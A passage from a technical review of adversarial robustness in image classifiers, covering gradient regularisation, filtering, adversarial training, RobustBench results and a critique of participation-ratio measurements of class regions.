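$$\|\nabla f\|_2^2 = \|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|_2^2 + \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|_2^2.$$

The penalty treats both parts equally, but a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part too far raises the rest of the training loss. If the network can change the two parts independently, it can shrink the perpendicular part without raising the rest of the loss. A moderate penalty should therefore mainly remove sensitivity perpendicular to the manifold.

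To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at different strengths. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and measured how much the output changed under random perturbations along it and perpendicular to it. With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to the perpendicular perturbations. Stronger regularisation first reduced only sensitivity to perpendicular perturbations. When it also began to reduce sensitivity along the manifold, accuracy fell steeply.

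The first stage is what we would expect if part of a network's sensitivity serves no purpose. But the manifold again comes from an autoencoder, so some of the directions perpendicular to it may carry signal.

The results also help explain why the gradients of robust networks are easier to interpret. An ordinary network's gradient usually looks like noise when one displays it as an image, while a robust network's gradient often shows the outline of the object. For very small random perturbations, the share of the squared change in output that comes from perpendicular directions is

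$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2}.$$

If this share is small, the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold, so adding it to an image produces changes that resemble the differences between real images. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent in the limit of small noise.

At intermediate levels of robustness, the networks' gradients were most similar to the changes that would make each image more probable according to a diffusion model. The similarity was lower for networks with little regularisation and for those regularised so heavily that their accuracy fell.

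In another experiment, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor, a part of the image independent of the label. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training widened the difference. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues likewise found that ordinary training suppresses much of the response to irrelevant features.

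A strict limit on the gradient can remove more than sensitivity to empty directions. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, approximate a classifier near a training image $x$ by a linear function. Let $v$ be the difference between the gradients of the correct class's score and another class's score, and let $\beta$ be the difference between the constant terms. The distance to the boundary between the two classes is then

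$$\frac{\langle v, x\rangle + \beta}{\|v\|_2} \le \|x\|_2 + \frac{\beta}{\|v\|_2},$$

with equality when $v$ points in the same direction as $x$. Any part of $v$ perpendicular to $x$ makes the classifier more sensitive without helping it classify $x$.

They prove that the classifier with the lowest training loss under such a limit responds only to changes along $x$ itself, which scale all of an image's pixel values by the same factor. The proof assumes that a model can change its loss on each training image independently of the others. This is more plausible when images are few and far apart, and networks trained on MNIST showed less of this alignment with $x$ when the training set included more altered copies of each image. The distance applies only while the linear approximation holds, so a nearby image of another class can make the true margin much smaller.

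### Filtering and projection

A filter removes chosen directions from every image, for example all frequencies above a cutoff. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the remaining directions. For a linear model,

$$\langle w, Px\rangle = \langle Pw, x\rangle,$$

so filtering the images is equivalent to setting the weights along the removed directions to zero. It works at once, with no retraining, and even if those weights are large. A perturbation along a removed direction never reaches the model, whether the model is linear or not.

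Removing directions without signal requires knowing in advance which ones they are. Zero-variance directions are easy to find, because they are perpendicular to the differences between training images. But if the training set is small, some of these directions may vary in new images and carry signal. Nuisance directions are harder to find, because their variance does not distinguish them from useful ones. In CIFAR-10, for example, removing the low-variance directions would also discard signal.

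Such a filter would also leave much of the fragility. If a linear model's weights are spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, keeping 512 of them reduces the norm of the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{3{,}072/512} = 2.4$, so an adversary would need a perturbation only 2.4 times as long for the same effect. If the model is more sensitive along the directions that remain, the filter helps even less. On ImageNet, for example, Maiya and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks were the most successful, and a low-pass filter does not stop these.

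One might hope that adversarial perturbations all lie in a few directions that a filter could remove. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, found something similar for single images. For each layer of a ReLU network, they took the difference between the values before ReLU, $z_\ell$, and those after it, $\sigma(z_\ell)$, and carried it back to the pixels through the earlier weight matrices:

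$$\psi_\ell = W_1^\top W_2^\top \cdots W_\ell^\top\big(\sigma(z_\ell) - z_\ell\big).$$

For their convolutional MNIST network, this gave seven directions in a 784-dimensional space. The network had 99.5% test accuracy, but adversarial perturbations at most a tenth of the image's length changed its correct answer on 28.0% of the test images. When they removed the part of each perturbation along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.2%. Removing the part along seven random directions lowered it only to 25.4%. The seven-dimensional subspace therefore accounted for about two thirds of the successful attacks.

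This does not mean that it contained two thirds of each perturbation. Seven random directions contain on average only 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length, but removing them stopped about 9% of the successful attacks. Many perturbations therefore seem to have pushed the input only just across the decision boundary, so shortening them slightly was enough to undo their effect.

We would also expect a small subspace if the network is nearly linear around an image. With ten classes, the prediction depends on nine differences between scores, and each has a single gradient. Perturbations perpendicular to these nine gradients have no effect, whatever the reason for the network's fragility. We therefore cannot tell from this result whether the seven directions carry signal.

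Johnson and Rim compute the seven directions separately for every image, so no fixed filter could remove them all. Their test also modifies existing perturbations, and an adversary who knew about the projection could look for new ones in the other 777 dimensions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for harmful directions during training, so no one has to know them in advance. It minimises the adversarial risk on the training images:

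$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. For each batch of images, an attack such as projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then reduces the loss on the perturbed images.

A linear classifier with labels $y = \pm1$ shows what this does to leftover weights. The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ is $-\epsilon y\, w/\|w\|_2$. With the logistic loss, each training example changes the weights by a positive multiple of

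$$y\Big(x - \epsilon y\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big) = yx - \epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Along a zero-variance direction, the first term is zero and the second moves the weight towards zero. The second term also shrinks useful weights, but the first term counteracts it for those weights. The perturbed images vary along directions in which the original images did not, so the loss now depends on the weights along those directions.

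The search for perturbations is slow because every step requires another gradient. Johnson and Rim measured about 5 seconds for one pass through MNIST with ordinary training and 110 seconds with a 40-step attack. They also tried penalising the network's response in a few directions computed from its layers, which took 13 seconds. Under perturbations a tenth as long as the image, accuracy was 71% after ordinary training, 88% with the penalty and 94% with the 40-step attack. The two robust methods did equally well against perturbations up to about an eighth as long as these.

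Many other defences only appeared to work because they made it harder for an attack to follow the gradient. The harmful perturbations still existed, and stronger attacks later found them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore maintain *RobustBench*, a leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and also accepts results from any stronger attack. It generally excludes defences that rely on randomness or useless gradients. The table shows its results as of May 2026.

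| Dataset and perturbation limit | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Ordinary network, under attack | Most robust network, unaltered images | Most robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 94.8% | 0% | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 94.8% | 0% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 76.5% | 0% | 78.6% | 59.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was 42.7%, for a network with 75.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Better results may be possible now, since the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *VanillaBench* reports higher robust accuracies for some of the same networks, such as 75.3% instead of 73.1% for one on CIFAR-10, because it counts only AutoAttack.

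The table understates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because its robust networks are larger than the ordinary ones and some used extra training data. Bunzel compared robust networks with published results for ordinary networks of the same architecture. On unaltered images, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. These are rough estimates of the loss, because the ordinary networks came from different sources with different training procedures.

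The loss of accuracy suggests that adversarial training suppresses useful features as well as directions without signal. If networks were fragile only along directions without signal, training could in principle remove the fragility without lowering accuracy, as filtering out those directions would. The loss could also have other causes, such as a harder optimisation problem or too little training data.

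Robustness to small perturbations does not always extend to other changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74% of images with heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified only 22% to 39%. Fog mainly changes low frequencies, and adversarial training increases a network's margins most at high ones. However, adversarial training improves average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across many kinds of noise, blur and weather.

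### How many images does a network assign to one class?

Robust accuracy describes a network's behaviour near real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead study all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like noise. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class:

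$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's confidence that $x$ belongs to class $c$.

To collect samples, they start with an image in which every pixel value is random, and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the confidence. They stop as soon as the confidence exceeds 0.9. From up to a million such samples they compute the participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variance. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along principal component $j$, it is

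$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4. The table compares the samples with real photographs of the same class.

| Network | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio, samples | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
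| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign vastly more images to a class than people do. They argue that this causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of the space of images must come close to every image.

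The expected squared distance from a random image to a flat $d$-dimensional set through another random image shrinks as $d$ grows. The difference between the two images has $D$ dimensions, each with variance 1/6, and moving within the set can remove $d$ of them. This distance is therefore $(D-d)/6$. With $D = 3{,}072$, it is 510 for $d = 10$ and 2 for $d = 3{,}060$.

A real class region has limited extent, which increases the distance. In their simulations with ellipsoids, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rose to 3,072. That is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the longest perturbation that the 8/255 limit allows. The geometric model therefore shows that the distance falls as $d$ rises, but it does not by itself produce adversarial examples within that limit.

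CLIP learns to match images with captions instead of sorting them into fixed classes, so its samples had to reach a similarity of at least 0.6 with a text prompt. Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple prompt, and pure noise about 0.25. One of the prompts was the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The samples looked like noise for all the prompts, and the participation ratio for the meaningless one was indistinguishable from the others. The high dimension must therefore come from the way CLIP processes images or the way the samples were made, and has little to do with the concept in the prompt.

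They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and random images had to change more before these networks classified them confidently. The squared distance between the original and changed images rose from nearly zero for the least robust network to about 600 for the most robust. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a few samples recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. The participation ratios for these classes were between 80 and 140. ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

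### Does the sampling method produce the high dimension?

The samples start as random noise, which has the highest possible participation ratio because every pixel varies equally and independently. A million pure noise images would have a measured ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 measured for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The procedure stops as soon as the network classifies a sample confidently, which for this network takes only a tiny change to the noise. The samples are therefore still almost pure noise, and their ratio mostly describes the starting images.

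If the search starts from photographs, the samples for the same network should have a participation ratio of about 10, because an adversarial perturbation is too short to change the variance of a set of photographs much. The same class region could therefore seem to have about 10 dimensions or 3,060, depending on where the search starts.

Salvatore and colleagues leave this question open. For one class, trucks, they repeated the procedure starting from photographs instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them, but the dimension of these samples is not reported. They show that the participation ratio of the CIFAR-10 samples levels off as the number of samples grows, which rules out a shortage of samples as the explanation but not an effect of the starting point.

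The low values for robust networks are more informative, because those samples also started as noise. The noise had to change a great deal for these networks, and the changes concentrated its variance in fewer directions. But the distance and the participation ratio are not independent measurements. A sample that has moved less keeps more of the noise's variance, so some of the correlation between them comes from the method. The method also varied somewhat, since the more robust networks often needed added noise or momentum for the search to succeed.

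The word "dimension" can also be misleading here, because in the usual mathematical sense the region above the 0.9 confidence threshold has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. A network's confidence changes continuously, so every image above the threshold is surrounded by other images above it. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions.

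A high participation ratio does not always make a classifier fragile either. Suppose a linear classifier separates bright photographs from dark ones by checking whether the average pixel value is above 0.5. It ignores every direction except average brightness, so the sampling procedure would change only the average brightness of the noise. The samples would keep their variance in the other 3,071 directions and have a ratio of about 3,071. Yet changing the classifier's answer for a photograph with an average of 0.6 takes a perturbation of length 5.5, eleven times the usual limit of 0.5.

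A better test would start from both noise and photographs and keep moving the samples at random within the class region after they reach the threshold. If the two sets of samples eventually had the same participation ratio, that ratio would describe the region rather than the starting point. The ratio for ordinary networks might still be high.
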